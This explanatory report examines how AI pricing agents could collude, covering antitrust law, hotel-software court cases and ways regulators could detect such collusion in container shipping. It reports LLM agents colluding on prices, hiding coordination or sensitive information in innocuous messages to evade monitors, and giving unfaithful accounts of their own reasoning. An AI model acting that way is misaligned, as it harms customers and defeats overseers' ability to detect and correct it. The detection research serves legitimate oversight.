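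When agents agree on a price by messaging each other, the collusion is explicit, and it is much faster than tacit collusion. The patient DeepSeek pairs, which could not communicate, took almost 200 rounds to settle on a common price, whereas agents that can communicate only have to propose one. Fish and colleagues also cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used their messages to collude.

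When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic regards this as collusion too, but the evidence is thinner. Sellers of identical goods may also match each other when they compete hard, so it matters whether the agents matched at a price well above their wholesale cost of 10. Anthropic did not publish the price levels or name the model used in this game.

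Agents that can communicate do not always cooperate. Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents could talk, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, whether that is holding a high price or undercutting.

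Researchers also warn that agents could hide coordination in messages that look harmless to a monitor.

On a shipping platform, the partners' scheduling agents would need to exchange messages about delays, spare slots and missed connections. They could also use those messages to discuss rates or capacity, which the agents in most of these experiments had no way to do.

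## Where the law draws the line between tacit collusion and agreement

Two shipping lines' agents could arrive at the same high rate by proposing it to each other in messages, or by watching each other's rates and learning that undercutting is unprofitable. Shippers would pay the same either way, but in the United States only the messages would normally be illegal. European law is similar for agents that only watch each other, but much stricter about rivals that share information.

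### Why US law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts take this to require an agreement, which they describe as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal per se, so courts do not ask whether it did harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Without an agreement, a high price does not violate Section 1, even if each firm charges it only because it expects the others to do the same.

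Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), gives two reasons why courts have tolerated tacit collusion. First, it is hard to prove, since rivals' prices often move together only because fuel costs or demand have changed. Second, there is no sensible remedy. A judge can order two firms to stop talking to each other, but can hardly order one to ignore how the other would react to being undercut. The judge would have to set prices or stop the firms from publishing prices that their customers need.

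Courts accept that an agreement can be tacit, which makes the vocabulary confusing. Firms that reach a shared understanding without putting it into words have a tacit agreement, which is illegal, whereas tacit collusion, in which firms only predict each other's reactions, is legal. Both can produce the same prices, so plaintiffs need further evidence, known as "plus factors".

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed three main kinds of evidence that rivals have an agreement: a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two count for less when a market has few sellers, because all of them would like higher prices and each may hesitate to undercut rivals who would notice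 at once. On a container route with few shipping lines, shippers would therefore mostly need evidence of a traditional conspiracy, like the airline employees' notes about waiting for "full cooperation" on fares.

### What European law adds

EU and UK competition law ban "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may adapt to what they see their rivals doing, but they may not have contact with rivals that reveals or influences what either side will do next.

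In Europe, as in the US, parallel prices alone are rarely enough to prove illegal coordination. In 1993 the European Court of Justice overturned a finding that wood pulp producers had coordinated their prices, because the structure of the market could explain the parallel prices. European law differs more from US law when firms exchange information. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the court held that a single meeting could be enough to establish illegal coordination. Judges presume that firms that stay in the market have used what they learned, unless the firms prove otherwise. A US court would normally treat such an exchange as evidence of a price agreement, or weigh its effects under the rule of reason.

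The closest European precedent for a shared platform is the *Eturas* case of 2016. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message saying that it was capping online discounts at 3 percent. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Court of Justice held that sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it. However, even without any communication between agencies, a court could presume that those that knew about the cap had taken part, unless they had objected publicly, reported it or otherwise shown that they did not go along.

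### Two appeals over the same hotel software

Cendyn sells software, formerly called Rainmaker, that forecasts demand and recommends room rates. Guests sued hotels that used it in Las Vegas and Atlantic City. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived the Atlantic City case. Both courts had to assume that the guests' factual claims were true and ask whether they made a violation plausible, so neither decided what the software does.

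| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other, through Cendyn, to fix prices |
| Private data | Hotels supplied it, but the guests did not claim that Cendyn used it to advise other hotels | Cendyn used each hotel's data to advise the others |
| Recommendations accepted | 90 percent, according to Cendyn's marketing | About 90 percent |
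| Overriding a recommendation | Staff needed permission | Only for "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did it |
| When hotels adopted the software | 2004 to 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissed | Revived |

The Las Vegas guests had claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's advice, but they dropped that claim on appeal. The Ninth Circuit therefore assumed that each hotel had chosen the software independently. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels pay the same firm and learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late checkout, but they still have reason to compete. The judges also thought that hotels might accept most of the software's recommendations because they trusted its advice. They called the licences ordinary sales contracts that did not limit how a hotel could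 price its rooms.

In the Atlantic City case, the trial judge had found no "rim", the agreement between competitors that connects the spokes of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The judge reasoned that the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years, that the complaint did not say Cendyn pooled their data, and that each hotel could still set its own prices. The Third Circuit rejected all three points. It considered the hotels' continued use of the software from 2018 rather than when they signed up, and noted that collusion might become possible only after enough rivals had begun to supply data. It found that the complaint did describe pooling, and that the guests could not explain how secret software worked before they had seen internal documents. The hotels' right to override the software's recommendations did not help them, because competitors who agree on prices are fixing them even if they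 sometimes depart from the agreement. The court acknowledged that the guests' case might well fail if the hotels had routinely ignored the recommendations.

The court also relied on the unusual economics of casino hotels. In 2019 casinos brought in about 55 percent of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City and rooms only about 19 percent, so a hotel that leaves a room empty also loses a potential gambler. According to the complaint, occupancy fell by 8 percent between 2017 and 2019, yet room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping their rates up in these conditions.

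That goes too far, because the opinion provides another explanation. The complaint described a concentrated market that is hard to enter, and in such a market each hotel might keep its rates high because it expects the others to match any cut. The claims about data are stronger. Each hotel allegedly knew that its recommended rates drew on its rivals' private data and that its rivals knew this too. Cendyn also allegedly led discussions with industry managers about avoiding price wars. If the guests can prove this, the hotels did much more than watch each other's prices.

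### How far the rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about whether the two courts applied different rules. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) sees a split over nearly identical cases. Arnold & Porter, in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), considers the rulings largely reconcilable because the guests in the two cases made different claims. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) give arguments for both views in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*.

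The text of the Las Vegas opinion mostly supports Arnold & Porter. The Ninth Circuit wrote that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law by agreeing to follow a third party's recommendations, and that its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared confidential data among the hotels. Such an agreement and such data sharing were the central claims in the Atlantic City case.

The courts seem to differ in how they read similar facts. The Ninth Circuit thought a 90 percent acceptance rate could mean that hotels trusted the software, while the Third Circuit thought it supported an inference of agreement. The Third Circuit was also willing to infer from how pricing algorithms generally work that Cendyn's software pooled data. This inference makes it easier for plaintiffs to reach the stage where they can demand documents, but it will not help them at trial if the evidence shows that the software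 kept each hotel's data separate.

A broader disagreement is whether a licence for pricing software can itself restrain trade in the market whose prices the software sets. The American Antitrust Institute argued that it can, according to MLex's *AAI supports US appellate rehearing of Las Vegas hotel algorithmic price-fixing case* (2025). The Ninth Circuit left open whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives an outside company the power to set its prices. The answer would matter a great deal to a shipping line whose vendor's agent quotes rates without human approval.

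The Supreme Court declined to review the Las Vegas case on 20 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026). At that point no appeals court had ruled the other way. The Atlantic City case has gone back to the trial court, where the guests must support their claims with evidence. In early August, Goerlich and colleagues expected the hotels to seek Supreme Court review, but noted that the Court often prefers cases with fully developed facts and may want to hear from more appeals courts first. Trial courts have also reached different results. Arnold & Porter list two rulings, from 2023 and 2024, that let claims against users of RealPage's and Yardi's rent software proceed, and a March 2026 ruling that dismissed claims involving the travel technology company Amadeus.

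### State laws and the missing federal guidelines

California's Assembly Bill 325, which amended the state's antitrust law from 1 January 2026, forbids firms to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade. The term covers any method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices or other commercial terms. This provision changes little, because such agreements were already illegal. A more important provision bars a firm that uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing another into adopting the algorithm's recommendations, even if the rivals have no agreement. Courts will have to decide whether a vendor coerces its clients by scoring them on their overrides of those recommendations. The bill also makes an important change to what plaintiffs in California must allege. They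 must still make an agreement plausible, but they no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law covers only rental housing but is stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 16 October 2025, and it took effect that December as the first statewide ban of its kind, according to Multifamily Dive. It targets software that processes data from several landlords and recommends "rental prices, lease renewal terms, ideal occupancy levels or other lease terms", as quoted by Newsday. Including occupancy makes economic sense because landlords can raise rents if they all hold some apartments empty. Several cities, beginning with San Francisco in 2024, had already restricted rent-setting software.

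RealPage sued to block the New York law in November 2025. It argued that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech by restricting lawful advice and analysis, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). The state replied that the software can let landlords charge much more than they could in a competitive market. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported on 3 November that a federal court had blocked part of the law. Laws that ban recommendations are more vulnerable to the free speech argument than California's, which is tied to agreement or coercion, because the Constitution does not protect agreements to fix prices.

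The federal agencies offer firms little guidance. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*). They opened an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026 and took comments until 24 April, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Justice Department asked specifically whether algorithmic pricing and data sharing need guidance. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July.

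In *The Prompt* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of former enforcers what the new version should contain. Several wanted the agencies to bring back safe harbours, which describe conduct the agencies will not normally challenge. One wanted to revive a 1996 statement on health care that firms in many industries had relied on. It protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five firms, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. Alliances with two to four members could not meet the five-firm minimum on their own. The Danish concrete prices were also about three months old, but the authority listed each plant separately, which the 1996 statement would not have protected.

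### Agents that collude without anyone intending it

Sethi argues that if two firms' agents learn to keep rates high, the firms should be liable under existing law, even if no manager wanted this or knew about it. In Sethi's view, neither of the two reasons for tolerating tacit collusion applies to algorithms. A court can test an algorithm far more directly than it can determine what a manager intended. It can also order a firm to use a different algorithm without setting prices or hiding them from customers. If a competitive algorithm would deliver the same efficiencies, the firm would lose no legitimate benefit by switching.

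Sethi proposes a different test for each type of algorithm. Experts would read the code of fixed-rule programs to see whether the programs reward and punish rivals. They would run learning programs in a simulated market to see whether the programs develop such a strategy. For a shared pricing tool, they would check whether clients' average price rises as more rivals adopt the tool, as Harrington also suggests.

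Courts have not yet gone this far. The FTC sued Amazon over Project Nessie, an algorithm that allegedly raised prices where it predicted that other retailers would follow. According to Sethi, the judge let the claim proceed in 2024 but treated the algorithm as one company's conduct, which could be illegal only under the FTC Act, and only if Amazon had anticompetitive intent. Intent may therefore matter more where there is no agreement, and an agent that learned to collude without its company intending it would be even harder to challenge.

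Sethi also claims that such liability would not deter useful behaviour, but the experiments make this doubtful. Calvano and colleagues' programs colluded far less with unfamiliar partners, so the verdict on a learning program would depend on the rivals the court's expert chose for the simulation. A test for punishment would also miss many of the language model agents that kept prices high while hardly retaliating. In the United States, successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses, which is a harsh penalty for something a firm could not have foreseen. Courts could be less harsh by ordering the firm only to change its software, at least until it had been warned.

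Regulators could avoid the question of agreement by setting rules for how pricing algorithms work. MacKay and Weinstein, whose 2022 article the Third Circuit cites on the risks to consumers, favour this approach because algorithms can raise prices without any collusion. A regulator might limit how often algorithms change prices or whether they may respond directly to competitors' prices. Developers would know the rules in advance, and nobody would have to prove what a program had learned. But a ban on using rivals' prices could make markets less competitive, because sellers in Wu and Zeevi's model that took those prices into account ended up at competitive prices.

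Regulators can also focus on results. The UK's competition authorities can investigate an entire market and impose remedies without finding that anyone broke the law. In 2014, after a two-year inquiry, they concluded that the structure of the British cement market made it easy for the largest producers to coordinate. They ordered one producer to sell a plant, restricted the publication of recent sales data and banned general letters announcing price increases. This is the most direct way to deal with tacit collusion, but it is slow, and regulators must judge how the market would work if it were competitive.

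Under US shipping law, the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) already judges filed agreements by their likely effect on costs and service, but it has never gone to court to stop one between ocean carriers. Such a standard may achieve little if the regulator has to predict and prove the effect on prices.

One argument for leaving tacit collusion lawful is that a manager may lawfully see a rival's rate and decide not to undercut it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, argues that automating a lawful practice does not make it unlawful. Better software can also strengthen competition. The Third Circuit cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker in which better demand forecasts increase each firm's temptation to undercut when customers are willing to pay a lot. If courts punished firms for high prices that their agents independently learned to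 charge, some firms would give up useful software to avoid being sued.

This argument is persuasive as long as tacit collusion is difficult, as it mostly was when managers had to interpret ambiguous signals from rivals. The argument would be much weaker if agents made tacit collusion routine. Evidence from real markets does not yet show that separately run agents have done this, so broad liability for them would be premature. Rules against pooling rivals' private data can still go ahead, because they do not depend on what an agent intended or learned.

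### Three arrangements between shipping lines

In the first arrangement, the members of an alliance file an agreement with the FMC that lets a shared agent plan sailings and cancel voyages. The members have openly agreed on capacity, so nobody needs plus factors to prove an agreement. On US routes, the shipping exemption protects them as long as the agent stays within the filed terms. If the agent used the members' confidential contract rates to decide which voyages to cancel, an agreement like the OCEAN Alliance's would not cover that use, and the members could lose their immunity for it.

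Between Asia and Europe, the same members would have to show that joint planning brings real efficiencies, that customers get a fair share of them, and that the restrictions are necessary. This would be difficult on a route with few lines because, as in the earlier example of three, the savings would have to be enormous to leave customers no worse off.

The second arrangement is an exchange of planned rates and bookings between rivals' agents, outside any filed agreement. If managers set it up for a US route, they would probably violate the Shipping Act by operating an unfiled agreement. They would also have no immunity, and the Department of Justice could prosecute them, as it did the car carriers. In a 2017 case over the car carriers' conspiracy, the Third Circuit held that customers could not claim antitrust damages for conduct that the Shipping Act prohibits, so customers would have to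 complain to the FMC instead.

The law is less settled if the agents started the exchange on their own. A carrier whose managers knew nothing about it could argue that it had not committed itself to anything. That defence would weaken if the carrier kept using the data after an audit or a log revealed the messages. Under the reasoning in *Eturas*, a carrier that discovered such an exchange on a European route would be safest if it objected publicly or reported it.

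In the third arrangement, each line runs its own agent, and the agents see only public information. High rates would be lawful under current US law and almost certainly in Europe too. Even an agent's private notes about avoiding a price war would not make the rates unlawful, because they would show only that it predicted its rival's reaction. Cendyn's alleged discussions about price wars were different because they involved managers from several hotels. But a line would take a greater risk if it let its agent announce future increases to see whether rivals followed. The container lines made such announcements publicly, without replying to each other directly, and the European Commission still investigated them for a possible concerted practice.

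## How collusion by agents could be detected

If each line's agent watches only public information, investigators will find no messages or meetings between rivals, and high rates alone prove little. They can still look for evidence of collusion in market data, tests of the agents, estimates of what each agent could have earned at other prices, and the records that agents and platforms keep. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) separates monitoring, the routine search for red flags, from auditing, a deeper examination of what monitoring finds. Market data suit monitoring, while the other methods mostly suit auditing because they need access to firms' software or files.

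### Screening market data

A screen is a statistical test for patterns in market data that competition would not easily produce. The simplest screen compares prices with an estimate of the competitive price, which requires data on costs and demand. In freight, fuel costs and demand change for every line at once, which makes false alarms likely. The table uses the earlier example of three lines that each have a unit cost of 30 and decide how much space to offer.

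| | Price | Total space |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate lines | 60 | 90 |
| Two of the lines plan their space together | 70 | 80 |
| Separate lines, fuel raises unit cost to 43.3 | 70 | 80 |
| Separate lines, demand rises by 40 and they add ships | 70 | 120 |
| Separate lines, demand rises by 10 and they have no spare ships | 70 | 90 |

A screen based only on price would not distinguish between the last four rows. Capacity data would rule out the two rises in demand as explanations, but not the rise in fuel costs. If fuel costs rose, three lines that never coordinate would raise their rates and withdraw space at the same time, exactly matching the joint plan.

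Fuel prices are public, so an investigator can subtract their effect and is unlikely to mistake a unit cost of 30 for one of 43.3. The margin for error is much smaller on a route with ten lines, where joint planning by two of them raises the price only from 40.9 to 42. A 4 percent rise in unit cost would do the same. Fuel use per container depends on the ship's speed, its size and how full it is, so an estimate could easily be off by 4 percent.

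Another screen looks for unusually steady prices, because colluding firms may avoid changes that rivals could mistake for undercutting. It needs only a price history, but it can flag innocent firms and miss colluding ones. In the earlier example of weak and strong weeks, agents that adjusted capacity every week made the price alternate between 60 and 80 instead of 40 and 100, without raising the average. The screen would flag this better planning as possible collusion. In Harrington's example, competing lines without software always charged 50, while lines that agreed to adopt a vendor's program alternated between 50 and 80.

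Investigators can also look for a break in prices or margins after firms adopt pricing software, as economists did with German petrol stations. They need to know when each firm adopted the software, and they need similar markets without it for comparison. Shipping lines rarely publish such dates. If several lines launched agents during the same spike in fuel prices, an investigator could not separate the effect of the agents from the effect of fuel costs. Collusion that takes years to develop may not produce a visible break.

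For shipping, the most relevant screen is a search for capacity cuts that demand does not explain. The *64th Annual Report* of the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), published in April 2026, shows how hard such cuts are to interpret. The three alliances cancelled sailings with space for 1.5 million TEU in the first half of 2024, 1.27 million in the second half and 1.55 million in the first half of 2025. The FMC attributes the usual first-half peak mainly to Chinese New Year, and the higher figures for 2025 largely to US tariffs and overcapacity.

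The OCEAN Alliance's share of the cancelled capacity rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025. It sent the FMC nearly 100 notices of blank sailings in 2025, while Gemini sent four. OCEAN's ships were also the fullest, at 101 percent of capacity on average, compared with 88 percent for Gemini. A screen for collusion would flag OCEAN, because an alliance that cancels sailings while its ships are full could be holding back space. But cancelling a sailing moves its cargo onto the remaining ships, so they fill up whatever the reason for the cancellation. The FMC suggests that the two alliances apply different thresholds for cancelling.

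Machine learning can combine several weak signals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* cites research in which machine learning improved screens for electricity markets, and in which a model trained on public tenders in one jurisdiction worked well in others. These models learn from known cases. Since no one has documented shipping agents colluding, a model for detecting them would have to learn from human cartels or simulations, which may leave different traces than real agents would.

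*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) points out that a price history records only the situations that arose. If no firm ever undercut its rivals, even perfect market data cannot show how its rivals' agents would have responded.

### Testing agents in a sandbox

An investigator with access to the agents can test how they respond to a price cut by running copies of them in a sandbox, a simulated market closed off from real customers. The investigator stops the agents from learning, forces one to cut its price, and watches whether the others punish the cut and then return to the high price. Calvano and colleagues did this with their Q-learning programs.

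Competing firms also match price cuts, so a rival's response to a cut is not enough to show collusion. The investigator has to check whether the response made the cut unprofitable. In the example of the two lines, a line that undercuts for a week earns 22 instead of 15. If its rival then retaliates for one week, the first line earns 10 that week, for a total of 32 over two weeks instead of the 30 it would have earned at the high rate. If the retaliation lasts two weeks, it earns 42 over three weeks instead of 45, so the cut is unprofitable.

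The test also needs a comparison, such as a forced price increase, because some Q-learning programs reacted to increases much as they did to cuts.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn map the agents' responses to every situation instead of relying on a single forced cut. Their strategy graph has a point for each combination of last period's prices, with an arrow to the combination the agents would choose next. With two sellers and three possible prices, it has nine points. In a competitive example, all nine lead straight to the pair of low prices. In a collusive one, seven lead first to the pair of low prices, which serves as the punishment, and then to the high prices. Collusion therefore shows up as a bottleneck that most paths pass through before returning to the usual prices.

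Several measures of this shape were derived from the 101 possible equilibria of the three-price game and tested on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices. The three most reliable measures correlated with the profit gain index at 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. Correlations of this size are high enough to decide which agents to examine further, but not to establish that a particular pair colluded. The measures need no data on costs, demand or competitive prices, so a spike in fuel prices cannot distort them.

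The method misses collusion between agents that punish undercutting forever. Suppose two agents charge high prices until one undercuts the other, then charge low prices permanently. From most points on the map, prices move to the low level and stay there, just as they do under competition. Of the 28 equilibria that the method classifies as competitive, 27 include a high price protected by this kind of punishment.

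Mapping how pricing agents respond to every situation requires access to both firms' agents and a small enough number of situations to map. With 15 possible prices, giving the Q-learning programs one more period of memory would raise that number from 225 to 50,625. The LLM agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments read 100 rounds of history along with their own notes, so an investigator could test only a tiny sample of the situations they might face. These agents' answers to the same situation can also vary from one run to the next.

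Testing agents in a sandbox may miss collusion if the sandbox doesn't resemble the market closely enough. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, warn that agents may receive very different information in use than in testing, and that a firm could hide the conditions under which its agent colludes. They compare such concealment to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Reading the source code instead is expensive, could expose trade secrets, and explains little about an agent built on a neural network.

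### Regret audits

Hartline and colleagues propose measuring a seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by pricing differently, given what its rivals actually did. A seller that competes should have little regret once it has had time to learn, while one that holds a high price has more because it passes up the profit from undercutting.

For T weeks of data, the formula is

regret = the maximum over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

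where u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p)

Here p_t is the rate the line quoted in week t, c is its unit cost, and x_t(p) is how much it would have sold at rate p that week. The rule σ replaces each rate with another, such as "quote 1,900 whenever the line quoted 2,000". The auditor looks for the rule that would have earned the most.

If both lines in the example quote the high rate every week, each earns 15 a week. Either line would have earned 22 by undercutting the other, so each line's regret is 22 − 15 = 7 a week. If they quote the high rate in only half the weeks and compete in the rest, each line's regret averages 3.5 a week. If they compete every week, each earns 10 and has zero regret, because no other rate would have earned more.

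The calculation deliberately holds the rival's rate fixed, even though a real rival would probably respond to being undercut, because the expected response sustains collusion. Suppose the auditor assumed that undercutting would start a permanent price war. Over a year, the line would earn 22 in one week and 10 in each of the other 51, an average of about 10.2. Keeping the high rate and earning 15 a week would then look like the best choice, and the audit would treat the threat of a price war as a justification for the high rate instead of exposing it. Holding rivals' rates fixed also lets a line pass the audit by its own conduct, whatever its rivals do.

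The audit does not count parallel prices against a seller. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher. If each hotel's price is its best response to that demand, none has any regret. The audit is therefore much less likely than a price screen to raise false alarms because of demand shocks.

The auditor has to consider replacement rules, which can change some of a seller's prices and keep others, as well as a single alternative price, because sellers may have private information about their customers. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, one seller always charges 0.66. Its rival can recognise customers who would not pay much, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The rival could not earn more by charging everyone the same price, because it would lose the benefit of telling customers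 apart. But it would earn more by replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker single-price test can also miss supracompetitive prices when neither seller has private information.

Measuring regret catches some cases that a punishment test misses. The agents in the four-seller LLM markets rarely retaliated. But if all four charged the monopoly price, each could earn 0.14 more a round by dropping its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs, so each would have a regret of at least 0.14.

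### What a regret audit needs and where it fails

The auditor can see what a line sold at the rate it quoted, but has to estimate what it would have sold at other rates. The original method requires an agent to choose each possible rate with some known probability. If it quotes a lower rate in one week out of ten, at random, the auditor counts the results of those weeks ten times. A line that sets its rate weekly would provide only about five such weeks a year. The 2025 version no longer requires an agent to try every rate. For rates the agent never chose, the auditor assumes the sales figures least favourable to the line that still fit the data. This lets more competitive agents take part, though a line that experiments too little could still fail the audit.

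Unknown costs are a bigger problem. The auditor knows only a range for a line's unit cost, and the line passes if its regret is low at any cost in that range. In the earlier example, two lines with no costs each sell 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price. If both charge the fully collusive price of 2.08, either could earn 0.17 more by cutting its own price to 1.67. But if the auditor's range includes a unit cost of 0.83, 2.08 is a line's best response at that cost, so its regret is zero and it passes. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers with high prices likewise failed the audit when the cost range was narrow and passed when it was too wide.

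In container shipping, a wide range of cost estimates would be easy to defend. An extra container on a half-empty ship costs little more than its handling, but a shipping line could argue for including a share of the cost of the ship, its fuel and its crew. The method also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the data, so an auditor would first have to adjust for changes in fuel prices.

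An audit of pricing agents can also miss collusion when ships are full. When two of the three lines planned their space together, they sold all of it at 70. Neither could have gained by quoting less, since it had no room for more cargo, so the audit would find no regret. The lines had restricted space through their schedule instead. An auditor who treated each partner as a separate firm would find a regret of 100, because adding 10 units of space would have raised that partner's profit from 800 to 900, but one who treated the pair as a single firm would find none. Before auditing a shared scheduling agent, a regulator would therefore have to decide whether the partners should be competing on capacity.

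*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general counterexample. Two sellers with no costs compete for a customer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Competition would push the price close to zero. The first seller uses a learning program that ends up with almost no regret. The second draws its price at random from fixed probabilities and never reacts to anything.

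If the second seller picks its price at random, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely, the first seller does best by charging 0.5. It then makes the sale half the time and earns 0.25 on average. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns about 0.125 on average. The customer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

The second seller can do better by drawing high prices more often. With many closely spaced prices, it does best when the chance of drawing a price above any p between 0.37 and 1 is roughly 0.37/p. The first seller then earns about 0.37 whatever it charges in that range, since it makes the sale 74 percent of the time at 0.5 and 41 percent of the time at 0.9. A slight adjustment to the probabilities makes a price near 1 the most profitable, and the learning program settles there. Each seller earns about 0.37, and the customer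 pays about 0.74.

The first seller would pass a regret audit, but the second would not. With its rival's price near 1, the second seller could have earned almost 1 a round by always charging slightly less, so its regret is about 0.6. Hartline and colleagues' guarantee of competitive prices applies only when every seller passes, so the counterexample does not contradict it. A regulator therefore cannot audit one firm and conclude that the market is competitive, nor can it exempt firms that ignore their rivals when setting prices.

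It also raises a fairness problem. The second seller is acting sensibly, because if it kept undercutting, the learning program would keep lowering its own price until neither earned much. Failing the second seller would force it to give up a profit it earned without an agreement or a threat. That may be good policy, since the customer pays nearly twice as much as they would even under random pricing, but it goes well beyond current US law.

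### Instructions, logs and access records

Records can show why prices are high, which the other methods can only suggest. Investigators should first obtain an agent's full instructions, including earlier versions, because small changes in wording changed prices substantially in Fish and colleagues' experiments. They should also find out how the firm developed those instructions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which software that automatically improved agents' instructions led the agents into stable tacit collusion near the monopoly price. The resulting strategy also worked in new markets. A manager could approve such instructions because they performed well, without recognising that they did so through collusion.

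LLM agents often write out their reasoning before they choose a price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used a language model to score sellers' reasoning from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (a high degree of coordination), and combined these scores with measures of prices. This is a sensible way to search thousands of log entries, but it depends on the reasoning accurately describing what the agent does.

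Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets of two or three sellers that ran for 300 rounds. They compared the factors each agent said influenced its prices with the factors that statistically predicted them. They also compared how cooperative each agent sounded with how it priced.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most, with a profit gain index of 0.98 against one rival and 0.36 against two. It wrote openly about cooperating, but its account of which prices influenced it was often wrong. In one three-seller run, its agents claimed to watch all their rivals, but the price data supported only one of the six possible links. GPT-5 described its influences most accurately but still kept prices above the competitive level, with indices of 0.56 against one rival and 0.27 against two. An investigator who checked only for inaccurate reasoning would have given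 GPT-5 low priority.

Lee and Park conclude, with good support, that reading an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. In their subtitle, they make the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", but by their own account, a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination from the logs alone. Their test of intent is also crude. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is higher than the rival's last price, so two agents that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral. The three-seller results varied widely and come from six runs per model.

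Agents may also conceal what they share. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents learned to hide sensitive information in a message about the weather after being told not to reveal it.

A platform's access logs are harder for an agent to disguise than the agent's own records, because the platform keeps them. They can show which agent read which data, and when. If a firm's pricing agent reads a partner's bookings at 9:00 and changes its rate at 9:05, the data may have influenced the rate, though a surge in demand could explain both events. Demand is a much less likely explanation if the agent stops reacting to its partner during a week-long outage of the data and starts again afterwards.

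*AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that a single firm's records cannot show whether agents collude, because collusion depends on how several agents respond to each other. An investigator would need logs from all the rivals, recorded on synchronized clocks, and a record of every software version. Most of the existing evidence comes from simulations, where researchers have all of this data.

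### What the Federal Maritime Commission sees

The US Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) has unusually detailed data for a shipping regulator. Alliances that file agreements with it must submit minutes of their meetings and figures on blank and delayed sailings, capacity, cargo volumes and revenue. Its staff also meet each alliance twice a year. The pricing data it has required since 2022 show prices by route, container type and service type, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

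These data are enough for most of the market screens. Staff could compare rates with capacity on each route and ask why sailings were withdrawn. The FMC says that, as shortages of space turn into a surplus, it will focus on whether alliances restrict capacity to raise rates artificially. But the reports describe results and meetings, while a sandbox test or regret audit would need the agents themselves or a record of each quote and its alternatives. Minutes would also become less useful if a shared agent made the decisions that committees make now.

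The FMC already supervises one shared digital platform, NYSHEX, more directly. Several lines cooperate on it under a filed agreement, and it has been developing indices of contract and spot rates that can be used to set contract prices. When the FMC let an expanded agreement take effect in May 2025, it required detailed advance notice of every further change to the platform's business model, products or services. Regulators could use a similar requirement to learn when an alliance's platform started giving price advice.

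All of this depends on shipping lines reporting fully and honestly. On 2 December 2026 the FMC ordered MSC and ZIM to explain why it should not fine them for possible violations of the Shipping Act. The case concerns agreements between managers, and no public account of it mentions AI agents.

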